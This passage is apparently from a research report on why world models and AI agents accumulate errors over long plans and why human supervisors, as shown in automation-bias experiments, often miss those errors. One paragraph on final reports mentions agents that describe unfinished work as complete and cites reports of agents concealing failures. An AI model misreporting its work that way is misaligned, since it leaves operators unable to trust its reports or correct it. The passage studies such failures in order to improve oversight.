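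The learner then looks up the value of a square inside the wall. No experience has corrected that value, so it is essentially arbitrary. If the learner began by treating unvisited squares as promising, the value is high, and it spreads to the real square next to the wall. The agent may then head for the wall instead of the goal, and it can never reach the imaginary square to find out that the value is wrong. Aminmansour and colleagues call such values hallucinated. Their remedy runs the model backwards from states the agent has visited, so that no real state takes its value from an imagined one. This method coped with an imperfect model in BorderWorld where earlier methods failed, and they found the same pattern in three standard test environments not designed to produce it.

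For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a lane that the model wrongly treats as passable, making it look like an excellent short cut. The plan's high score and short travel time would give the supervisor little reason to suspect an error.

### Why a drifted rollout can still look right

Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state from the current one. This training rewards a plausible next step but doesn't compare the fortieth prediction of a rollout with the fortieth real state. A rollout can therefore drift from the facts without any visible break. In the market-square example, each stretch fits the one before it, and only information from outside the rollout, such as a clock at the footbridge, would reveal the mistake.

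A model with low one-step error can still make errors that grow over a long plan. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows this with a simple video game called Shooter. The player fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model receives only the current image, so when a bullseye is in the centre, it cannot predict which way the bullseye will move next. It can predict everything else perfectly. In a rollout, the model with the lowest possible one-step error gets a bullseye wrong in the second image. That image is unlike anything in its training data, so the third contains more errors, and within a few steps the targets themselves start to disappear.

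An operator would notice vanishing targets. But Talvitie describes a second model that makes the same mistakes on real images and still predicts sensibly when its input is slightly wrong. Its targets stay in place, so a planner can use it to aim. The remaining error is a misplaced bullseye in an otherwise normal picture. This robustness improves planning, but it can also remove the obvious breakdown that would have alerted a supervisor.

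Talvitie's method trains such models on their own flawed predictions, with the real next state as the correct answer. It works less well when the world is random. Suppose a coin lands heads and stays that way, but a perfect model of the coin has sampled tails. The model then correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but the training treats this as an error because the real coin shows heads.

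Training for realistic video brings a similar risk. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports that, in tests, video models still break physical laws even as their pictures improve. Some developers now add rewards for physical plausibility, but these are still incomplete proxies for correctness, especially where objects touch. A prediction can also be physically possible but wrong, such as an empty market square at an hour when the square will be crowded.

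### Remedies and their limits

Engineers can reduce the growth of error by limiting K. A model with K = 0.9 has a bounded error for any length of rollout, and Asadi and colleagues reported benefits from controlling the constant in neural networks. But if the real world magnifies differences by more than the model's K allows, limiting K also makes ε larger. Suppose the real world turns a difference of 1 m between two states into 1.1 m, while the model allows at most 0.9 m. The model's prediction must then be wrong by at least 10 cm for at least one of the two states.

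Another approach is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) trains policies with branched rollouts, which start from a state the system has really visited and run the model for only a few steps. Repeating this from many real states gives the learner plenty of practice while leaving errors little time to grow. The paper's first mathematical analysis was so pessimistic that, taken literally, it put the best rollout length at zero, meaning no use of the model at all. The researchers could justify short rollouts only after measuring how well models predict the results of unfamiliar behaviour.

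The experiments supported short rollouts more clearly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also found that predicted and real rewards on Hopper were closely correlated, and that the model tended to underestimate real rewards across their tasks. So a learner doesn't inevitably exploit its model's errors, at least when the rollouts are short.

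Choosing how short to make rollouts involves a tradeoff. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that rollouts that are too short can produce a short-sighted policy that does not account for what comes after them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollout length to where the model seems reliable. Neither approach solves the supervisor's problem, because short rollouts are used to train a policy, while an operator who has to approve an hour-long trip still needs a prediction for the whole hour.

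Developers can get some warning of where a prediction may fail by training an ensemble, which is a set of models trained on different samples of the data, and comparing the models' predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disagreement suggests the models are extrapolating beyond their training data. A planner can therefore avoid plans on which the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models with the same design and similar data can share a mistake. If all the recorded trips took place on days without a market, every model will predict an empty square with high confidence. A planner that avoids disagreement will still accept the route through the square, and an uncertainty display based on the ensemble would show the operator nothing unusual.

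Many systems instead predict in a latent space, the internal code described earlier. Leaving out irrelevant detail, such as the texture of the paving, lets the model concentrate on what matters for decisions. But the predictions still feed back into the model, so errors can still grow, and a supervisor can't read the code. *Roadmap* argues that turning the code back into pictures helps to trace what information it has lost, although precise pictures are not the goal. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* analyses a more radical option, in which a model estimates a plan's final score directly, without predicting the intermediate states. Its error isn't automatically multiplied by the number of steps, but it may still be large, and the operator gets only a score, with no sequence of events to check.

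The most direct remedy is re-anchoring, or restarting the rollout from a fresh observation. In the example with ε = 1 cm and K = 1.1, a perfect observation every 10 steps keeps the error below about 16 cm for the whole trip, compared with 11.6 m after 50 steps without any observations. If each observation is itself off by 2 cm, the bound rises to about 21 cm, because the model magnifies that error too. *Roadmap* concludes that none of the usual remedies, including re-anchoring, eliminates compounding error.

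Re-anchoring starts each new rollout from the robot's real position, but it cannot improve the forecast that the operator approves before the trip, which still carries the full 50-step error. During the trip, each new rollout looks accurate over its next few steps. Yet the expected arrival at the market square can slip by a minute or two with every update, without any single update looking alarming. To catch this drift, a person or an automated check has to compare the latest forecast with the one the operator approved.

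## Tests of how world models and AI agents fail on long tasks

The bounds on compounding error describe the worst case over a long plan. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure the errors that actually occur, both in world models that predict video of a robot at work and in AI agents that carry out long chains of steps. Few of these benchmarks test whether a supervisor would notice the errors, but if researchers need a recording of the real outcome to find an error, an operator without that recording will probably miss it.

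### Video predictions compared with real robots

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against recordings of robots and human hands doing simple tasks, such as picking up fruit and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts, about 40% of which fail. Each model receives only the first image and the full sequence of movements, and has to predict the whole video. The overall score is the average of three scores from 0 to 100, which measure whether each attempt ends in the right state, whether the arm and the objects follow the right paths, and how well the picture around them matches the recording.

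The table gives the results for five models on the G2, a robot made by the company AgiBot.

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording | Paths, full recording | End states, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 74 | 63 | 73 | 60 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54 | 27 | 25 | 33 |
| DreamDojo | 51 | 27 | 18 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 50 | 30 | 29 | 38 |
| IRASim | 49 | 35 | 38 | 42 |

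The full-recording scores understate the decline because they include the more accurate first 30 seconds. Cosmos 3 scores 54 in the first 30 seconds and about 17 in the rest, assuming that a recording lasts two minutes and every second counts equally. *WALL-SS* (2026) avoids this by scoring successive parts of a 60-second rollout separately.

GE-Sim 2.0 declined least, but its underlying model had already been trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot, and several of the benchmark's authors work at AgiBot. On a different make of robot, GE-Sim 2.0's lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from 20 points to 7.

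All the models predicted the robot's movement better than its effects on objects. In the first 30 seconds on the G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm's path and 45 for the objects' paths. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the predicted video shows it picking the fruit up. An operator watching that video would see the arm move as commanded and the task succeed.

Duan and colleagues also showed 119 people pairs of predicted videos and asked which was more accurate. Their choices agreed with the benchmark's scores 88–93% of the time. But the participants had the real recording to compare with, so the result does not show that they would have noticed the errors without it.

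Other errors are easy to see. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), predicted videos typically degraded severely after about 300 frames and became too blurry to be useful for the longest tasks. *WorldProbe* (2026), which tested ten video models on long explorations of a scene, found that earlier models tended to collapse while more recent ones generally kept a higher minimum quality. Training a model on its own rollouts also helps. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues did this in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), and people in a blind study preferred the resulting videos 80% of the time. Wrong outcomes have proved harder to eliminate. Duan and colleagues still found them in models from 2026, so hidden errors may remain even after the visible breakdowns are gone, as in Talvitie's video game.

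A model's accuracy over one second is a poor guide to its accuracy over thirty. *Ropedia W0* (2026) compared seven models' predicted images with real ones, using a standard measure of pixel error in decibels, where higher is better. After about one second, the best model scored 29.3 and the worst, DreamDojo, scored 22.3. After 31 seconds, the early leader had fallen to 12.4, with about fifty times as much squared error as before, and DreamDojo had the highest score, 13.0. This measure cannot show whether an operator would notice the errors, because a sharp picture with everything slightly out of place can score as badly as a blurred one.

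*PiL-World* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a viewer would notice. Judges mark the first frame with an obvious hallucination, such as an object that vanishes or an arm that jumps, and the score is how much of the video comes before that frame. A smooth video of a successful grasp could get a perfect score even if the real grasp failed, so the paper also compares predicted success with real success.

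### Predicted and real success rates

Developers also use world models to estimate how often a robot policy will succeed, which saves them many trials on a real robot. They usually check the estimates with the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which is 1 when the two rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, with the language model GPT-5 judging from the predicted videos whether the robot had succeeded.

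A high correlation means that the models rank policies well. The predicted rates can still be wrong, because the correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were 20 percentage points too high. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise describes the predictions as valuable for ranking policies, although the predicted rates do not always match the actual ones.

*DreamTrue* (2026) shows where the rates go wrong. It tested four policies on three two-armed tasks at two levels of difficulty, and compared success in the predicted videos with success in a conventional simulator. For the baseline model, the line that best fits the results is

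predicted rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087

The line gives 82% at a true success rate of 80%, and 18% at a true rate of 10%. The baseline overestimates the worst policies most because it shows failed grasps as completed. The paper's model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

People who judged the outcomes in these videos recorded more successes with the baseline model than the simulator did. This suggests that a false completion can look like a real one. However, their task was to record what each video showed, and an operator looking for errors might do better.

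A model can predict the overall success rate correctly and still be wrong about the particular plan a supervisor has to approve. For example, if five of ten deliveries are going to fail, the model might predict five failures but expect them in the five deliveries that will succeed.

### Calibration of stated uncertainty

A supervisor could check selectively if the model marked the parts of a prediction most likely to be wrong. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) write that video models normally cannot do this. They added a small network that estimates the probability that each small part of the predicted video is within a chosen distance of the truth. They trained versions of this network with measures such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the result (1 if the part is accurate, 0 if it is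 not). The average score is lowest when the estimated probability is the true one.

Such estimates are calibrated if about 80% of the parts marked "80%" turn out to be accurate. Mei and colleagues reported good calibration on recordings of real robots, and their method also detected unfamiliar conditions in trials with a robot arm. The method displays the estimates as a heat map over the video, with higher uncertainty in areas that contain hallucinations. This could give an operator a warning that the video alone would not. But the map, like an operator's trust, can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in the areas that matter, such as the few patches around the fingertips that show whether a grasp succeeds.

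*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) measures calibration by the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and its accuracy. This is a weaker test than checking whether confidence matches accuracy. A model that gave 99% confidence to every accurate video and 98% to every inaccurate one would rank them correctly, but anyone who took those percentages literally would trust the inaccurate videos too.

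### Long chains of steps by AI agents

The simplest model of a long task gives every step the same chance of success, independently of the others, and treats any error as fatal. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is 90%. Half of all runs have failed by step 69 in the first case and by step 693 in the second, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks.

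In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models carry out steps they do not have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the first models tested, was almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

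To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. They scored each new turn only on whether the model had correctly added the latest number to its previous total. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect with a correct record, but were still less accurate when the record contained errors. The researchers suggest that language models learn to continue text in the way it has begun, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

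Further errors in an already flawed run make that run worse but don't reduce the share of flawless runs. Suppose an agent averages one error per 100 steps, but its errors come in bursts of five. A burst then starts at about 0.2% of steps, and 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82% of 100-step runs contain no errors. The operator sees mostly flawless runs and occasionally one that is badly wrong.

Agents can also repair their errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But when Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier totals, some improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while others made new arithmetic errors as they checked. Removing older turns from the record worked better, though this suits only tasks in which the agent no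 longer needs those turns.

An operator would have to redo the sum to notice these errors, because a wrong total in the output looks just like a right one.

Part of this result does not hold for newer models. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The paper also reports how many additions a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six without written reasoning. These figures are probably out of date as well. The paper cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI agents, that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

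Addition is much simpler than most agents' work, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that agents had compounded their own earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An operator reading the log would probably notice that loop. An agent that misjudged its progress because it trusted its own earlier output would be harder to notice, since each later step would fit the false belief.

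### Finding the first error and believing the final report

In the addition task, every turn has one correct answer, so researchers can see exactly which step went wrong. Sinha and colleagues noted that in realistic tasks, whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement. An operator who notices a broken program at step 50 may therefore have to read back through a long log to find the wrong conclusion the agent drew at step 5, and the steps in between may all be reasonable given that conclusion.

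Mitchell and colleagues describe three kinds of tool hallucination: an agent may call a tool that does not exist, call a real tool with the wrong settings, or misreport what a tool returned. Calling a nonexistent tool usually produces an error message, which the operator can see if the interface shows it. A tool called with the wrong settings may return a normal-looking answer to the wrong question, such as the stall times for a different market. To catch a misreported result, the operator has to compare the agent's summary with the tool's original output.

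Yin and others, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that current efforts to improve models' reasoning make tool hallucination worse. In the addition task, training models to reason stopped them from copying their own errors. Reasoning training may therefore remove one source of long-horizon error while adding to another, so a better score on long calculations does not show that an agent uses its tools more reliably.

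A false report of success can hide any of these errors. An agent may misjudge its progress and sincerely describe unfinished work as complete, and Mitchell and colleagues also mention reports that conceal failures. An operator who sees only the final message cannot distinguish the two, and she cannot judge how far to trust that message from a benchmark's success rate. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and admits to half of its 20 failures. Of its 90 reports of success, 10 (11%) are false. If it admits to none of its failures, 20% of its reports of success are false. To estimate the risk of a false report, testers have to record what the agent claimed as well as what it did.

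### Warnings that a narrow task leaves out

A report can also be accurate and still leave out the most important fact. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested language models on 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each included a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the emergency.

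The study's name comes from inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one task miss something else in plain view. In a visual version, Shin placed a star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models to count ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the four models mentioned the star in 79–96% of cases.

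Answer length seems to affect whether the models mention the emergency. When asked one question about the nodule, they gave very short answers and almost never mentioned the emergency. When asked three questions, they gave longer answers, and Claude Haiku mentioned the emergency in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still left it out.

A narrow instruction can therefore lead the operator into an omission error. The report contains no false statement, and the models completed the requested nodule work-up in about nine out of ten cases. She could find the omission only by looking at the scan herself or asking a broader question. Similarly, a delivery operator who asks an agent only about delays might get a correct timetable that doesn't mention a barrier across the footbridge.

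A fair objection is that the models were following instructions. This is convincing for the order to report only the nodule, but less so for the work-up, since that request did not rule out mentioning an emergency. Shin replies that the task people are given also causes inattentional blindness in humans. In either case, the operator does not get the warning.

One newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, largely avoided the problem. It reported the emergency in 83–96% of cases under the narrow instructions, and in 96% even when told that any extra warning would count as a failure. GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency under narrow instructions, though only 9 valid comparisons remained for the work-up request and 21 for the stricter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Shin did not test the newer models that the makers of GPT-5 and Gemini have since released. The study is also small,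 uses artificial cases and relies mainly on other language models to judge the answers. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios with more conspicuous hazards.

Shin also had a second model check each scan description for anything the first report had left out. It found the emergency in all 24 scenarios that contained one, but raised a false alert in 3 of 24 scenarios without one. If those rates held in a hospital where one scan in 100 contained an unreported emergency, 1,000 scans would produce 10 real alerts and about 124 false ones.

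## Laboratory experiments on monitors and decision aids

Researchers can test whether people catch an automated system's errors by making the system fail at chosen moments and counting how many failures people notice. Psychologists were doing this with flight simulations on desktop computers by the early 1990s. Because the researchers plant each failure, they know what the person should have done, which is often unclear after a real accident.

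### Steady automation and missed faults

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine detected only some malfunctions, and the participants had to spot the rest. The share it detected stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

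After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer failures than those with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This supports the idea that competing tasks draw attention away from automation. It is weaker evidence against the vigilance account, because each session lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive.

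Parasuraman and colleagues compared automation of steady reliability with automation whose reliability changed. Their result suggests that people relax when automation behaves the same way for a while, but it does not show how much further they relax as automation improves. The earlier example, in which a better planner let through as many errors as before, depends on the size of that further relaxation.

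### The same events with and without an aid

Everyone in that experiment had automation, so it could not show how well people would have done without it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without automation in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. A gauge in the red returned to normal after ten seconds even if nobody had noticed it.

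Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always right. There were 100 events over about 67 minutes. The table gives the average number each group handled correctly.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
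|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

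The aid still improved the total score. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it announced correctly and about 6 fewer on the other twelve. The students would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those twelve did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the events it announced correctly.

Too much trust does not easily explain these errors, because the students underrated the aid and still followed it when it was wrong. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving the right instruction, but the students put both figures at about 82%. Students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the wrong instructions (correlation 0.66), while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions followed fewer (correlation −0.44). The report's text describes the second relationship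 the other way round, which its own figures contradict. The students answered these questions after the trials, so catching a wrong instruction may have lowered their opinion of the aid.

The two groups tracked the moving target about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people move their attention from automated tasks to manual ones. If the students with the aid had spent less time on the gauges and more on the target, they should have tracked it better. The two groups also found the work equally difficult. Perhaps the students with the aid made less effort overall, although they reported trying just as hard.

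In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students with the aid, some alone and some in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member, who also had multiplication problems to solve, did not significantly change either number.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

The students had only ten minutes of practice, so they may have relied on the aid because the work was new to them. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported an experiment with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how such pilots responded to a false fire warning on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

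Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the crew-alerting display. During the flight, the display showed a false fire message, and almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

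The pilots shut down the engine even though they had said that doing so without other signs of fire was the less safe choice. They knew the right rule but didn't apply it, which weakens the defence that ignoring a real fire is far worse than stopping a healthy engine.

When the pilots described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot may have believed at the time that he saw a second sign of fire, or he may have added it to his memory later to make sense of what he had done. Either way, a supervisor who sincerely reports having checked may be wrong. To catch the false warning, the pilots had to notice that the other signs were absent, which is probably harder than noticing a plainly wrong reading. The operator who approved the market-square route had a similar problem, because nothing on her screen looked wrong.

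Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of their assigned condition, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This was a post hoc finding, and it may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. The equipment again changed what people did despite their professional training.

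### Did they fail to look, or look and decide wrongly?

Skitka set out two explanations for commission errors. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine in response to a warning may not have looked at the other indicators, or may have looked at them and given the warning more weight. A record of the final decision does not show which occurred. Alberdi (2009) raises a related objection to the word "over-reliance", because it suggests a single cause for errors that several mechanisms can produce, and so encourages remedies, such as training, that do not address all of them.

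The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues designed a task that separates checking from deciding. Participants supervise a simulated automated life-support system and step in when it develops a fault. An aid diagnoses the fault. Before acting on the diagnosis, participants can open the readings behind it, and the researchers can see which ones they open.

Suppose 40 people receive a wrong diagnosis and 20 accept it. If 15 of those 20 never opened the readings that contradicted it, making the readings quicker to open might help. If 15 of them opened all of those readings, quicker access would do little, and the designers would have to find out why people misread or discounted them.

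The method also gives researchers more data, because they can measure checking even when the aid is right. Suppose a participant usually opens two of the five readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. Researchers can record that shortfall on every fault, whereas she will make a visible error only when the aid is wrong. The required number of readings also sets a standard for complacency in advance, which avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to.

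For a slow error, researchers would have to record which readings the delivery operator opened and also whether she had both the latest forecast and the one she approved in front of her. Even that would not prove that she compared them.

### Automation that informs and automation that chooses

The wrong prompts in these experiments told people what to do. A simpler aid might only highlight a reading and leave the decision to the person. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch and Wickens (2013) pooled 18 experiments to see what changes as automation takes over more of the work. They used the four stages described earlier, from gathering information to carrying out an action. The degree of automation rises when a system takes on a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

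Higher degrees of automation improved the joint performance of people and machines in routine operation but worsened it when the automation failed. The harm was clearest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. This is probably because people who have to choose an action must work out what the information means and what will happen next. If the system chooses, they can approve its choice without doing either. For the delivery robot, this is the difference between a screen that marks crowded streets and one that recommends a route. The exact point at which the harm increases is uncertain because there were only 18 experiments.

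Whether a higher degree of automation is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm follows. Suppose it raises the success rate in routine work from 90% to 95% but lowers the success rate after failures from 60% to 30%. If every mistake does equal harm, the higher degree is better as long as the automation fails in less than 14% of cases. If a mistake after a failure does 50 times as much harm as a routine one, the higher degree is better only if the automation fails in less than about 0.33% of cases.

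Later work found the same trade-off in a single task. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) had participants predict conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control simulation. Participants with an aid were more accurate than those without one when the aid was right, but made more errors than those without one when it was wrong.

### People who reject good advice

In other experiments, people relied on automation too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a human would.

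Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recruited 128 people online for a task that resembled watching a naval radar screen. Each participant moved a ship step by step among six others, one of which was either hunting or shadowing it. All the ships made about a quarter of their moves at random, so participants had to build up evidence over many steps. In earlier versions of the task, unaided people identified the right ship and behaviour about half the time. An aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship made participants faster and more accurate, but they still did worse than they could have. Explaining why the aid had chosen that ship made little difference.

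Patton and colleagues note that people working with aids usually perform somewhere between the unaided person and the aid alone. In the two experiments on time pressure in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people with the aid mostly did worse than the automation alone. *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* points to overconfidence as one cause. Participants trusted their own judgement about as much as they trusted a system that was significantly better at the task.

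A supervisor can catch most of an aid's errors and still make the result worse. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The supervisor overrides it in 20 cases, which include 6 of its 10 errors. Her detection rate is 60%, but she also turns 14 right answers into wrong ones, so the two together are right in 82 cases. A researcher who reported only the detection rate would miss this drop in accuracy.

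People may also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands with the kind of decisions public officials make. They found no general automation bias. But participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this selective adherence. It did not appear when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the officials more careful.

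In an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 260 people reviewed job applicants that an algorithm had supposedly scored. One group received scores biased against some applicants because of their ethnic background. Participants in that group changed more of the scores than the others did, yet when the researchers asked, about 60% of them had not noticed a bias. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' ethnic group were more likely to miss it.

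This bias is somewhat like a slowly growing error, because any single score may look reasonable and the problem shows only across several applicants. Participants seem to have corrected individual scores without recognising the pattern. An operator could likewise correct one late arrival after another without suspecting that the planner has the wrong speed for the canal path.

Experience with AI may also affect how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A little familiarity may therefore be riskier than none, though identifying aircraft in an online survey is very different from supervising a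 system at work.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments use different comparisons. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. The second comparison shows no automation bias if people follow both sources equally often, even if they follow bad advice most of the time. Studies of under-reliance often compare people's performance with that of the aid alone, so any override that makes the result worse counts as under-reliance.

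The tasks also differ in how well people can do them unaided. The students could read a gauge almost perfectly, so relying on the aid led to mistakes they would not otherwise have made. The hostile ship was hard to find, so the aid was usually more accurate than the participant's own judgement. A person who is equally willing to follow advice in both tasks can therefore over-rely on automation in the easy one and under-rely on it in the hard one.

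Algorithm aversion also requires people to see the algorithm's mistakes. In Skitka's first experiment, participants got feedback only during practice. A student who missed a gauge that went into the red without an announcement and returned to normal ten seconds later might never have known. Similarly, an operator who never learns of a slow error is unlikely to develop the distrust that people show after watching an algorithm fail.

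In the time-pressure experiments, an aid could offset some of the harm from hurrying, but only if its advice came after the person had made her own assessment. An operator who receives a finished route has made no assessment to compare it with. She is therefore more like the pilots with the fire warning than a forecaster choosing between her own estimate and an algorithm's.

### From an hour in the laboratory to months of supervision

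These experiments are short, and the aids in them fail often. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. If it had failed on one event in 1,000, a participant would have needed about 133 hours at the same pace to encounter 12 failures. Researchers can instead give each participant a single failure after a long run of success, but then each participant supplies only one result. With 40 participants and a detection rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about ±14 percentage points.

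Testing people with a single failure may also be more realistic. People tend to watch more closely after catching a failure, so an average over six failures can hide poor detection of the first. Together with the prevalence effect, this suggests that laboratory detection rates overestimate how often people would catch failures in automation that rarely fails.

Low stakes could make these experiments overstate automation bias. A student who misses a gauge loses nothing, and a pilot might check a fire warning more carefully with real passengers aboard. The pilots' results make the use of students a less serious objection than it seems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency. Experiments with students or with pilots in a simulator cannot show how much the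 fear of a real accident would change their behaviour.

Most of the planted failures, such as a gauge in its red zone or a warning without the usual signs, were also easy to see for anyone who looked. The hostile ship is closer to a slow error, because its behaviour became clear only over many moves. People without an aid got that task wrong about half the time, even though they knew one of the six ships was hostile. A supervisor looking for a slow error does not know whether one exists, so she would probably do worse.

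## Simulator and test-track experiments with automated planners and vehicles

The delivery operator has to judge a whole plan rather than read a gauge. Airline pilots face a similar task when a storm blocks their route and they have to choose a new one using a forecast that may be wrong.

### Flight plans around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how 30 airline pilots replanned flights with a computer's help. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. One screen showed a map with the weather, and another showed the fuel, arrival time and turbulence for up to four routes. After about 90 minutes of training, every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order.

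Ten pilots used each of three designs. In the first, the pilot sketched a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time. The second also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. In the third, the computer also suggested a new route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one, on the assumption that the pilot wanted to avoid all turbulence and rain.

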